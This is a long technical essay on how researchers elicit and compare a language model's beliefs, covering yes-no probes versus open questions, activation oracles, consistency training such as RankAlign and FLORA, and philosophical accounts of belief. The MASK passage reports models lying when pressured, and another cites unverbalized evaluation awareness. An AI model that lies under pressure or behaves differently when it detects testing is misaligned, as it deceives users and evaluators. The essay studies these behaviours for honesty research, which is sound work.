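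Gekhman and colleagues also trained the classifier only on questions that the model answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced at a high temperature, so the classifier had to tell apart two answers to a question whose answer the model probably knew. Earlier researchers had often paired right answers with invented wrong ones, to which models assign low probability, so a classifier could learn to detect improbable text. Others had labelled whatever the model produced, which risks teaching the classifier to detect whether the model knows the subject at all.

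Even with these controls, the comparison may favour the internal probe, which learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the yes-no probe used a single untuned prompt. Some of the gap between them might disappear if the model got similar practice at yes-no questions. The classifier may also have learned to favour answers that look like database entries, because every right answer in its training data exactly matched an entry in the database that the questions came from. The answers that the researchers added to the test lists came from the same database. Using the right answers to other questions as decoys would test whether the classifier has this bias.

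Gekhman and colleagues call what the internal probe detects "hidden knowledge", but it may be knowledge that is hard to recall. They themselves compare it to having a name on the tip of your tongue. The internal probe reads the model's activity after the model has processed the answer, so, as with a yes-no probe, the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. The internal probe's advantage over an open question therefore includes the ordinary gap between recognition and recall. Only its advantage over the yes-no probe shows information that the model had but didn't use when it judged the answer.

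The gains in accuracy were also modest. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly. Letting the internal probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the right answer to the list whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0 percent. Most of the improvement came from adding missing answers, which requires the tester to know the right answer already.

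### Tools that answer in words

To read an answer without a list of candidates, researchers need a tool that produces words. In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed *LatentQA*, in which a second language model answers questions about the first model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes each training example as a piece of activity, a question about it and the right answer. For example, the activity might come from a model told to talk like a pirate, and the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" The second model learns to answer such questions from the activity alone.

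Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a much wider range of questions. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study with extra training. Its prompt contains the question and one placeholder for each vector it is to read. At an early layer, the researchers add the vector *v* from the original model to the oracle's own activity *h* at the placeholder, after scaling *v* to the same length:

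h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The oracle then generates its answer as any language model would, but without the original text in its input.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicted the words that came before or after the activity it was reading. Another 336,000 were yes-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. Only 64,000 were questions about a model's instructions, like the one about the pirate. The oracles therefore had much more practice with yes-no questions than with open ones.

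An oracle can also get an answer right without reading the model's belief. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activity and work out the answer from the text. If the text was "The city of Paris is in Italy", an oracle could recover the sentence and use its own knowledge of geography to reject it. Tests of these tools therefore often use facts that appear nowhere in the text and that the oracle never learned.

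#### Yes-no and open questions to an oracle

Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test in both formats. They invented 100 people, gave each a favourite sport, food, drink and so on, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They then gave the models only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracles about the resulting activity. On open questions, such as "What is this person's favorite food?", the oracles for models with public weights were right about 14 percent of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time.

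The oracles scored higher on yes-no questions than on open-ended questions about the same facts, but guessing alone would get half of the yes-no questions right. Karvonen and colleagues don't correct for this, so their results don't show which format gets more information out of the activity. No other study seems to have compared the two formats on the same facts and corrected for guessing. Training settings also affect the comparison. For Claude, changing how quickly the oracle learned sometimes improved its answers in one format and worsened them in the other.

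The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80 percent of the open questions about the invented people correctly but only about 55 percent of the yes-no ones. In contrast, the small models that Davidson and colleagues trained on invented facts learned to judge answers before they could produce them. The models in the later study had learned to write whole biographies, so they may have become good at producing these facts without learning to check them. They may also have leaned heavily towards either "yes" or "no", but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they did.

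For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes-no questions than the models whose activity they read. This suggests that the activity contained information that the models did not use in their own yes-no answers. A tester relying on those answers would have concluded that the models had learned almost nothing about Maria Silva.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared free-text answers with a choice among known candidates. The researchers used models trained to give hints about a secret word, one of 20 possible words, but never to write it. They either let the oracle answer freely or calculated the probability it gave each of the 20 words and took the most probable one. The table shows how often each method found the word, as a percentage of 6,000 trials.

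| Model | Free text | Choice among 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3 | 55.0 |

Random guessing among 20 words is right only 5 percent of the time, so it can't explain much of the difference. When the free-text answer was wrong, it almost always contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, choosing among the 20 words gave the right answer. Even when twenty free-text attempts had all failed to name the word, choosing among candidates gave the right answer about a quarter of the time.

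An oracle can thus fail to produce an answer that it would pick from a list, just as an ordinary model can. However, the researchers compared open-ended questions with multiple choice, and didn't ask a separate yes-no question about each word, such as "Is the secret word blue?"

Even a small change in a question's wording can affect the oracle's answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo then gave an oracle the activity from 16 such replies, including the tokens that stated the recommendation, and asked about the same activity in three ways. The oracle named walking in 2 of the 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model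 going to say walk or drive?"

This study covered only one model and one question, but it shows that an oracle's failure to answer an open question is weak evidence that the activity lacks the answer. The two-way question is also limited, because the oracle has to choose an option even when the activity contains no answer. When Jo supplied activity from unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic, the oracle still answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. Given this bias, a "drive" reading would have been little evidence of what the activity contained, but the oracle's "walk" readings went against the bias.

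The order of the options in a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was being tested. The paper asked about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders and averaged the results, because the oracle might favour whichever word came last.

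## Measuring agreement and training for it

Few comparisons so far show clearly whether yes-no probes and open-ended questions elicit the same beliefs. Some used different facts for the two formats, some showed the model only correct candidate answers, and several compared scores without correcting for guessing. A reliable test has to avoid all three faults in a single experiment.

### A procedure for comparing the methods

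The tester should start from a list of facts and write an open question and several yes-no probes for each. Both kinds of question should ask for the same level of detail and make it equally clear whether there is one right answer or several. The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones.

At least three candidates are useful for each fact: the right answer, a wrong answer of the same kind, and the model's own answer to the open question. Including the model's own answer separates consistency from correctness. A model that answers "Sydney" to the open question and then "yes" to Melbourne is wrong both times, so a tester who only marks replies right or wrong will count this as agreement, even though the replies contradict each other.

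Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, point out that if a model judged only its own answers, it would look perfectly consistent by always saying "correct". They prevented this in two ways. On some tasks, they asked at random for either a right answer or a wrong one, so a consistent model would have to reject about half of its own answers. On others, they showed the model its answer next to a competing answer and shuffled the order.

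The tester should also ask about the opposite claim and swap the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions to cancel a bias towards either answer.

Every question needs several runs, because two methods shouldn't be expected to agree with each other more often than repeated runs of the same method do. If a model gives its usual verdict on a yes-no probe 92 percent of the time, two runs of that probe will match in only 0.92² + 0.08² = 85 percent of cases. Agreement of 83 percent between the two methods would then need little explanation.

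The tester should decide how to score refusals before seeing any results. Counting refusals as wrong answers treats caution as ignorance, but leaving them out tends to remove the hardest facts. The safest approach is to list refusals separately and report the results both with refusals counted as wrong and with them left out.

Even a coherent answerer would produce some disagreements, like the detective who names Ann but says "no" when asked whether Ann did it. When a model gives an answer and then rejects it, the tester can ask in a third conversation for the probability that the answer is correct. The two replies are compatible if the model gives 0.4, but much harder to reconcile if it gives 0.9.

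### One hundred facts

Suppose a tester tries this on 100 facts, with one open question and one yes-no probe per fact to keep the arithmetic simple. Half of the probes contain the right answer and half contain a wrong one. She marks each reply right or wrong and gets these hypothetical results.

| | Open question right | Open question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no probe right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
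| Yes-no probe wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The methods give the same result for 60 + 15 = 75 facts, so the raw agreement is 75 percent. Much of this would occur even if the two results were unrelated. Both would then be right for 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 percent of the facts and wrong for 0.20 × 0.35 = 7 percent, which makes 59 percent in all. A standard measure called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

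κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.39.

Kappa is 0 when two methods agree no more than unrelated results would, and 1 when they always agree. In this table it can't exceed 0.63, because one method scores 80 and the other 65, so they must differ on at least 15 facts. Kappa can also be low when agreement is high. If the four counts were 90, 4, 4 and 2, the methods would agree on 92 percent of the facts, but kappa would be only 0.29, because unrelated results would agree on 89 percent. A tester should therefore publish all four counts along with any summary.

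Answers to the yes-no probes were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the open-ended questions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 25 facts on which the methods differ were equally likely to favor either one, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 4 times in 1,000. But the higher score may not reflect more knowledge, since a yes-no answer is much easier to guess than a name.

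Let *k* be the share of facts that the model can judge. Suppose it always judges those correctly and gets half of the others right by guessing. Its score on the yes-no probes is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 0.80 gives k = 0.60. The model can judge 60 percent of the facts and name 65 percent, so correcting for guessing removes the yes-no probes' lead.

We can also apply the formula to each column of the table. Of the 65 facts the model could name, it judged 60 correctly, which implies it knew 55 and guessed the other 10. Of the 35 it couldn't name, it judged 20 correctly, which implies it knew 5 and guessed 30. After correction, the model knew 55 facts with both methods, 5 only with the yes-no probe, 10 only with open-ended questions, and 30 with neither. Agreement rises to 85 percent and kappa to 0.68, so guessing had made the two methods look less alike than they were.

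All of this assumes that a model knows a fact fully or not at all. If a model remembers only who won a basketball game, the formula will wrongly credit it with knowing the score. If the wrong candidates are tempting, the model may do worse than chance on facts it doesn't know, and the formula will give it too little credit. We also assumed that the model never makes a mistake on a fact it can judge and never guesses a name correctly.

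A tendency to answer "yes" does no harm here because half of the candidates are right. If all were right, the correction would be far too small for a model with that tendency.

The correction makes less difference to GPT 5.4's basketball scores. Its average of 84 percent on the yes-no probes gives k = 0.68, still well above the half or so that the model could produce on open-ended questions. Random guessing therefore can't explain the whole gap, although partial knowledge might.

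A stricter design shows the model a correct and an incorrect answer for each fact and gives credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always says "yes" then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

How the tester handles refusals can also change the agreement scores. Suppose the model had declined to answer the open question for 10 of the 20 facts in the upper right cell. If the tester leaves those facts out, raw agreement rises from 75 to 83 percent and kappa from 0.39 to 0.56, although the model's replies are the same.

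### Agreement in real models

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026). They asked each model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had that property. In one of the twelve tests, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer the rewritten question. They scored 3,951 such pairs of responses, covering 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule.

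Some tests offered two possible verdicts and others several, so they corrected each score for the level *p* that chance would produce:

adjusted score = (observed agreement − p) / (1 − p).

This formula has the same form as kappa, with the expected agreement fixed in advance. When *p* is one half, it is the guessing formula from the example, where (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

Scores varied widely between tests and between models. The adjusted score averaged 0.89 across models when a model judged a single example it had given of a concept, and 0.60 when it judged its own list of examples. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that its example had all the attributes it had listed. Noise explains only some of the failures. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the tests five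 times each, 92 percent of the runs matched the most common outcome for that test.

They acknowledge that the correction assumes a model without any grasp of the concept would pick its verdict at random, when such a model might instead approve everything. In many of the tests the consistent verdict is approval, so a model that approved everything would score very well. The randomized requests of Li and colleagues guard against this.

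In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, whether different ways of finding gaps in a model's knowledge find the same gaps. They compared six methods of sorting questions into those the model supposedly can answer and those it can't. They measured the probability of the model's answer, asked the model how confident it was, and asked whether its previous answer was correct. They also asked whether it needed more information, added a "none of the above" option, and trained a classifier on its internal activity.

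Zhao and colleagues first changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options. With Mistral 7B and the method based on answer probabilities, 75 percent of the questions stayed in the same group after the reordering. This raw agreement is the same as in our invented table, and it hid a similar problem. Of the questions classed as unknown before or after the change, only 28 percent were classed as unknown both times. For known questions, the overlap was 72 percent. Their main measure, the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, was 0.40. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for its confidence instead, the measure was 0.31 after the options were reordered.

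Part of the instability comes from the model. Mistral changed its answer when the options moved on about a third of the questions that the probability method classed as known both times. The methods also contribute. For the method that asks the model whether it needs more information, putting one simple solved example before each question left an overlap of only 0.04 for Mistral. The model may have copied the reply "No" from the example.

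The usual summary score for these methods did not reflect most of this. For Mistral, the method that asks the model to check its own answer scored 0.50 both before and after the small changes, but the overlap after reordering was 0.46. The method found about as many real gaps as before, but a different set of them.

Two different methods sometimes agreed on as few as 7 percent of questions, far below the 50 percent expected by chance from two coin flips. I don't think this shows that the methods detect opposite things, because two methods that rank the questions in the same order will still disagree on almost all of them if one classes nearly every question as known and the other nearly every question as unknown. The cut-offs did vary this much, since the standard procedure that Zhao and colleagues used sometimes set them as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When they replaced the extreme cut-offs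 with 0.5 in one set of tests, the overlap after reordering rose from 0.05 to 0.48. A comparison of the methods' classifications should therefore come with a comparison of their rankings, which don't depend on the cut-offs.

All their questions were multiple choice, and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for open-ended questions or the largest current systems. But larger models weren't reliably steadier. Several methods did no better with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with much smaller models.

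### How an honesty test settles on a belief

Anyone testing a model for lying must resolve conflicts between elicitations. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues turn every fact into a statement with one part missing. The missing part can be a choice between two values, as in "The US poverty rate in 2020 was/was not above 5%", or a number, as in "The US poverty rate in 2020 was ___". A second model reads each reply and fills in the missing part. It has to be strict, so it leaves the part blank if the reply only reports what "some people say". A program then compares the value from the neutral questions with the value the tested model gave under pressure.

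The three repetitions of the neutral question will reveal replies that change from run to run but not a consistent bias, because a model that leans strongly towards "no" may say "no" all three times. The indirect questions, which cover only two-valued facts, might catch this bias. But each statement has only one kind of missing part, so the benchmark doesn't check whether a yes-no probe and an open question about the same fact would agree.

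Ren and colleagues' honesty score is the share of cases without a lie. When a model's neutral replies conflict, they classify the case as "no belief" and don't count it as a lie, so it raises the score as much as an honest answer does. The table shows the effect for three of their models, in percent. We calculate the last two columns from the others.

| Model | Explicitly honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score |
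|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 |

"Neither" covers cases in which the model evaded the question under pressure or had no stable belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model whose beliefs were accurate in only 23 percent of cases, lied less often than any other model in the full results. But when it took a position, it was honest only about half the time, compared with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

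Ren and colleagues noticed that larger models gave consistent replies more often, which gave them more opportunities to be caught lying. Larger models also had lower honesty scores. When the researchers left out the cases with no belief, the link between size and lying weakened but didn't disappear. The automatic labels also contain some error. They matched human labels on 86 percent of 150 hand-labelled cases.

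The same ambiguity affects later work that uses the benchmark. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used MASK to test three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B more honest by adjusting its internal activity. The model's score rose from 53.6 percent to between 75.5 and 81.2. Ren and colleagues had found that this model didn't lie in 55.1 percent of cases, but was explicitly honest in only 24.7 percent. The starting score is close to the first figure, so it probably includes evasions and missing beliefs. If so, some of the improvement could come from the model becoming vaguer or less consistent.

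### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Li and colleagues used this example to introduce an early attempt to remove such conflicts by training. In their tests, GPT-4 was consistent 76 percent of the time and Alpaca 30B, a model with public weights, 60 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1, these results are 0.52 and 0.20.

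Li and colleagues had Alpaca answer questions and judge its own answers, discarded every pair in which the answer and the judgment conflicted, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the trained model's replies, without needing anyone to label the correct answers. Consistency rose from 60 percent to over 90 percent, and they report that the quality of the answers and the accuracy of the judgments also improved. Their explanation is that an answer is more likely to be right if the model both gives it and confirms it.

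Keeping only the answers that the model confirms improves the training data only if the model confirms its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and confirms 80 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. The filter keeps 48 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about 86 percent of the training data is right. If the model instead confirms all of its wrong answers, the filter keeps 48 right and 40 wrong, and only about 55 percent of the data is right, compared with 60 percent before filtering.

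#### Matching the order of all candidates

Li and colleagues checked only answers that the model had produced. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, wanted agreement on other candidate answers too, because people often use models to judge answers from elsewhere. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, gave "fruit" as the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

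They measured agreement as the correlation between generator and validator scores, both expressed as log-odds. For Gemma, on a test about categories like this one, the correlation was 0.76 over all candidates, but only 0.55 among the right ones and 0.45 among the wrong ones. The overall figure was higher partly because both scores separated right candidates from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that they agreed closely about which right candidates were better.

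Their training method, also called RankAlign, takes two question-and-answer pairs, the first of which has a clearly higher generator score. It then trains the model to give "yes" a higher probability for the first pair than for the second. In its simplest form, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log σ(log P(yes | first) − log P(yes | second)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If the two log probabilities are −1.0 and −0.5, they are in the wrong order and the loss is 0.97. If training swaps them, the loss falls to 0.47. The method compares the two probabilities only with each other, so neither has to match a generator score exactly.

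The correlation rose by about 0.32 on average, but accuracy sometimes fell sharply. With Gemma on TriviaQA, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the model became worse at both tasks. The share of right answers that it confirmed fell from 64 to 40 percent. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answers among those it would produce fell from 0.53 to 0.10. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.1 if it always comes tenth. Llama models of similar size kept most of their accuracy in producing answers, so the damage isn't inevitable.

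#### Letting the better judge lead

RankAlign makes the yes-no verdicts follow the model's open answers. In their July 2026 paper, Rodriguez and colleagues reverse the direction, using tasks on which the model judges replies better than it ranks them when producing them. They call the new method FLORA. It takes two replies to the same prompt whose validator scores are clearly different. If y⁺ is the reply that the validator prefers and y⁻ is the other, the loss is

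loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) + λ_G × (loss on producing right replies) + λ_V × (loss on judging replies).

Here *s* is the generator score corrected for how common a reply is, a correction that follows from the theorem explained earlier. The first term rewards agreement. The other two are ordinary training on replies labelled right or wrong, weighted by the constants λ_G and λ_V. When the validator scores the reply labelled wrong above the one labelled right, Rodriguez and colleagues leave the pair out so that the model doesn't learn to copy a known mistake.

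They tested FLORA on following instructions, writing short programs and giving examples of categories. In each cell below, the first number is the chance, in percent, that the generator score ranks a right reply above a wrong one. The second is the correlation between generator and validator scores. For FLORA, the table gives the better of two versions, which differ in how they correct for common replies.

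| Task and model | Untrained | Labels only | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 78 / 0.36 | 74 / 0.30 | 75 / 0.30 | 85 / 0.63 |
| Programs, Gemma 4 31B | 73 / 0.22 | 85 / 0.29 | 87 / 0.41 | 94 / 0.76 |
| Programs, Qwen 3.5 9B | 66 / 0.30 | 94 / 0.56 | 90 / 0.70 | 89 / 0.69 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 81 / 0.48 | 88 / 0.64 | 92 / 0.75 | 93 / 0.74 |

FLORA did best on instructions and on programs with the larger Gemma model, but labels alone produced a good part of the improvement. They accounted for more than half of the larger Gemma's gain in ranking, and for Qwen they did better than FLORA. The choice of version also matters a lot. On instructions with Gemma 2, the other version ranked right above wrong only 61 percent of the time, well below the untrained model. The instructions test used only 20 prompts.

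The training didn't seem to damage the models' judgment. The larger Gemma's verdicts on programs went from 71 to 88 percent correct, while the smaller one's verdicts on categories fell from 87 to about 85. It's still unknown whether users would notice any difference. Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed sets of replies, many of which a model would rarely write, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that the training changes the reply a model gives by greedy decoding.

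This kind of training could also affect honesty tests. A model whose neutral replies conflict less often will have fewer "no belief" cases in a test like MASK. More of its false statements would then count as lies, and its honesty score could fall even if its behavior under pressure stayed the same.

### When a model agrees with its own mistakes

Agreement between the methods is useful evidence of accuracy only if they don't share their errors. In our table of 100 facts, the model gets 15 wrong both ways, and all 15 count as agreement. Training for consistency without labels can't correct a mistake that the model both makes and confirms. Li and colleagues' filter keeps such pairs, so training may reinforce the mistakes. Since they report that accuracy improved overall, any harm must have been smaller than the gains on their tasks. Labels reduce the risk, as in FLORA, but only for facts that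 somebody has checked.

Mancoridis and Hitzig looked for a link between consistency and mistakes in medicine. They used a collection of doctor-confirmed errors that language models had made in realistic clinical cases. They tested ten models on a set of medical concepts, which gave 440 combinations of model and concept. For each combination, they measured how often the model reproduced the known errors, how consistent it was on that concept, and how accurately it answered ordinary medical exam questions.

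More consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after allowing for exam accuracy. Their regression coefficient on consistency was 1.116. A rise in a model's adjusted consistency from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore multiplies the odds of a mistake by e^(0.3 × 1.116) = 1.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 58 percent. They call this the *consistency dilemma*, because people who build automated systems want models that apply the same standards when writing and reviewing.

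The association comes almost entirely from differences between models, and there were only ten models, so the result is weaker than the 440 combinations suggest. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for results from the same model being related, the p-value rose from less than 0.000001 to 0.036. The models averaged 90 percent on the exam questions, so exam accuracy may not have captured all the differences in their medical ability.

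The association also became substantially weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which the model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to judge it. This test resembles a common error in the medical collection, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out a warning or a sign that the patient needs urgent care. A model that readily approves incomplete answers might make that error often and also score well for consistency. In that case, a tendency to approve would explain the association, and a test with randomized labels might show no dilemma.

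Within a single model, the coefficient for this association fell to 0.147, well within chance, so a model wasn't noticeably more or less likely to make mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently. A doctor would have learned almost nothing about which of a model's answers to trust by checking where it agreed with itself.

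## Which answer counts as the model's belief

Suppose a language model can't answer "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" but says "yes" when asked whether Oasis did. It says "no" about other Manchester bands, so it isn't agreeing with everything. The yes-no probe suggests that the model believes Oasis played its first gig there, but the open question suggests that it doesn't.

People are often in the same position, and philosophers disagree about how to describe them.

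### Information within reach

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, start with the "reverse" phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s. These contained the same listings as ordinary phone books but sorted them by number instead of by name, so a hacker who had only a number could find the name at once.

Human memory can be just as lopsided. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack is asked who lives in apartment 23-H and can't answer, though he says he knows. But when someone asks how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe his state of mind with an *access table*, which lists the information he can use immediately under each condition.

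| Condition | Information Jack can use |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and has to give the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He hears an apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

We can't explain why Jack answers only one of the two questions by saying simply that he believes this fact or that he doesn't. If he believes it, he should be able to answer both, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. One could say instead that he has a memory, which becomes a belief only when something brings it to mind. Elga and Rayo reply that we would then have to list which questions bring it to mind, and that list would amount to another access table.

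The table for our model would list the fact about Oasis in the row for yes-no probes but not in the row for open questions. Elga and Rayo don't think access under a single condition is enough for belief. As a rule of thumb, they would credit the model with the belief if its table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with that belief. Someone who believes this about Oasis would name the band when asked, mention it in a history of the club, and correct a friend who credited another band. Our model could correct the friend but probably couldn't do the other two. On this view, the model may be a borderline case of belief even when we know everything about how it answers.

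The table is also useful when two answers contradict each other. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. Another witness might pick beardless men and describe a bearded one. We could call both witnesses confused about the beard, and Ren and colleagues' rule would record no belief for either because their replies conflict. An access table distinguishes the two witnesses, so we can use it to predict what each will do next.

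Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, objects that this makes beliefs too erratic to explain what people do. Mary's belief that eating beans every day will keep her healthy explains why she eats them every day. But if that belief guided her only under certain conditions, which might have nothing to do with beans or health, we should expect her to eat them only now and then.

Elga and Rayo can partly answer this, because they require the conditions to be broad enough to give a systematic description. A row for "asked to confirm a named answer" could cover thousands of facts. But they also favour giving each row credences that obey the laws of probability. If a model confirms both an old and a new answer when only one can be right, the table would therefore need a separate row for each candidate, and with enough of these rows it would become a list of the model's replies.

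An access table allows yes-no probes and open questions to bring out different information, but it doesn't predict which will bring out more, so a tester has to ask the model both kinds of question to find out.

### Belief relative to a question

Hoek's own theory is more systematic. He holds that every belief answers a particular question, and guides what we do only when we face that question. In his main example, Juliet comes home to a note saying that somebody upset has called. Part of the phone number is smudged, but she instantly recognises it as Romeo's from the last four digits, 6300. She goes to his house, and when nobody answers, she runs to a phone booth. She dials 212-529 but can't remember the last four digits.

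On Hoek's account, Juliet faced the question "Whose number ends in 6300?" at home and "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?" in the phone booth. She had an answer only to the first. Holguín also ties belief to a question, in his account of guessing, but Juliet's problem is that she can't recall the digits at all, not that several answers seem likely.

Hoek uses decision theorists' tables to connect choices to questions. If you are choosing a wine without knowing what the host is cooking, your table might have a row for each wine and columns for chicken, beef and herring. Your choice raises the question "What's for dinner?" because the columns are its possible answers. Similarly, whether our model should say "yes" depends only on whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, while the name it should give depends on which band played its first gig there. The model seems to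 face two different questions and could have a belief relative to one but not the other, in which case neither reply would misreport what it believes.

Seth Yalcin, who defended question-relative belief before Hoek, explains such gaps by the number of bits it takes to represent a question, which grows with the number of possible answers the question separates. This suggests that yes-no questions should be easier. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, give a counterexample from chess. "What's the position?" takes about 133 bits to represent, but a player can answer it by looking at the board. "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes one bit, but answering it may require more calculation than anyone has time for.

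#### Why Hoek's rules make the answers agree

Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *Idle Questions*, argue that Hoek's theory can't even explain Juliet. Hoek calls a question *part* of a larger one if any full answer to the larger one settles it, as "Who did it?" settles "Did Ann do it?" He has two rules for such cases, and they cause the problem:

- If you believe an answer to a question, you also believe what it implies about any part of that question.
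- If you believe an answer to a question and an answer to one of its parts, you believe both together as an answer to the larger question.

In the phone booth example, Juliet can't dial Romeo's number, but the combining rule implies that she should be able to. She believes that the number starts with 212-529, as a partial answer to "What is Romeo's number?", and that the answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is yes. Because the yes-no question is part of the open one, the rule implies that she believes his number is 212-529-6300, which would let her dial it.

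The same reasoning applies to our model. If it believes anything in answer to "Which band was it?", such as that the band came from Manchester, then its yes-no belief that the band was Oasis should also lead it to believe that the answer to the open question is Oasis. If it already believes that in answer to the open question, the other rule implies that it believes the same when asked the yes-no question. Hoek's rules therefore exclude almost all of the disagreement that his theory seemed to explain.

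The rule about parts also causes trouble on its own. Kipper and colleagues imagine Chip, who knows that the security code on his bank card is 107. "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?", so the rule implies that Chip believes his code is prime, even if he has never worked that out. A real example is the language models that could state a person's birth month but couldn't say directly whether it was even.

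Hoek can't easily drop the rules, because he derives both from his principle about how beliefs guide action. Kipper and colleagues point out that his proof of the combining rule relies on a questionable assumption, so he might be able to give up that rule, although he uses it elsewhere to explain why reasoning is useful. Without it, his theory would allow a model to confirm an answer it can't produce, but not to believe an answer it produces and disbelieve the same answer in a yes-no probe. Some models do reject right answers that they have produced, though a bias towards "no" could make a model reject an answer it believes.

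### Belief under normal conditions

Kipper and colleagues also think Hoek ties belief too tightly to action. Juliet might normally remember Romeo's number but forget it when she panics or when loud music is playing. She might be able to say it but not dial it. The question is the same in each case, so something else must explain why she succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

They compare a belief to a match's disposition to light when struck. A match won't light without oxygen, but we still call it flammable because oxygen is normally present. Similarly, to believe something is to be disposed to act on it under the conditions that count as normal for that belief. They reply to Hoek's worry about capricious beliefs with the example of fragility, which we use to explain why vases break even though fragile things break only under certain conditions.

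Their fuller account adds a time limit and the procedure, or *algorithm*, that someone uses to make decisions. On this account, someone believes something if their algorithm acts on it within the time limit whenever conditions are normal. By acting on it, they mean avoiding any option that, if the belief is true, is sometimes worse than another option and never better.

In one of their examples, Chip might be able to pick out his security code in a multiple-choice question, even one that includes "none of the above", but be unable to write it in a blank. This is similar to the difference between yes-no probes and open-ended questions. The time limit also resembles a constraint on language models, which can do only limited computation before a one-word reply.

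Under Kipper and colleagues' proposal, whether our model has the belief about Oasis depends on which conditions count as normal for it. The model has the belief if being asked about Oasis is enough, but lacks it if normal conditions include being asked to name the band. Nobody has settled what is normal for a language model. Normal conditions could include a long system prompt, room to reason, or a demand for a one-word answer, so a tester could get either verdict by choosing among them. This seems to be the largest gap in the proposal, which Kipper and colleagues call tentative. Testers can at least state the conditions when they report a belief.

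### Limits of processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that we don't need to divide a mind into separate states to explain why it can't access some of the information it has. A system may have a single set of beliefs but be limited in what it can do with them.

The article uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a simple machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one number is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both components register "odd", which implies that the sum is even. But nothing the machine does depends on whether the sum is even until someone adds a component that compares A with B. The added component only lets the machine use information it already had.

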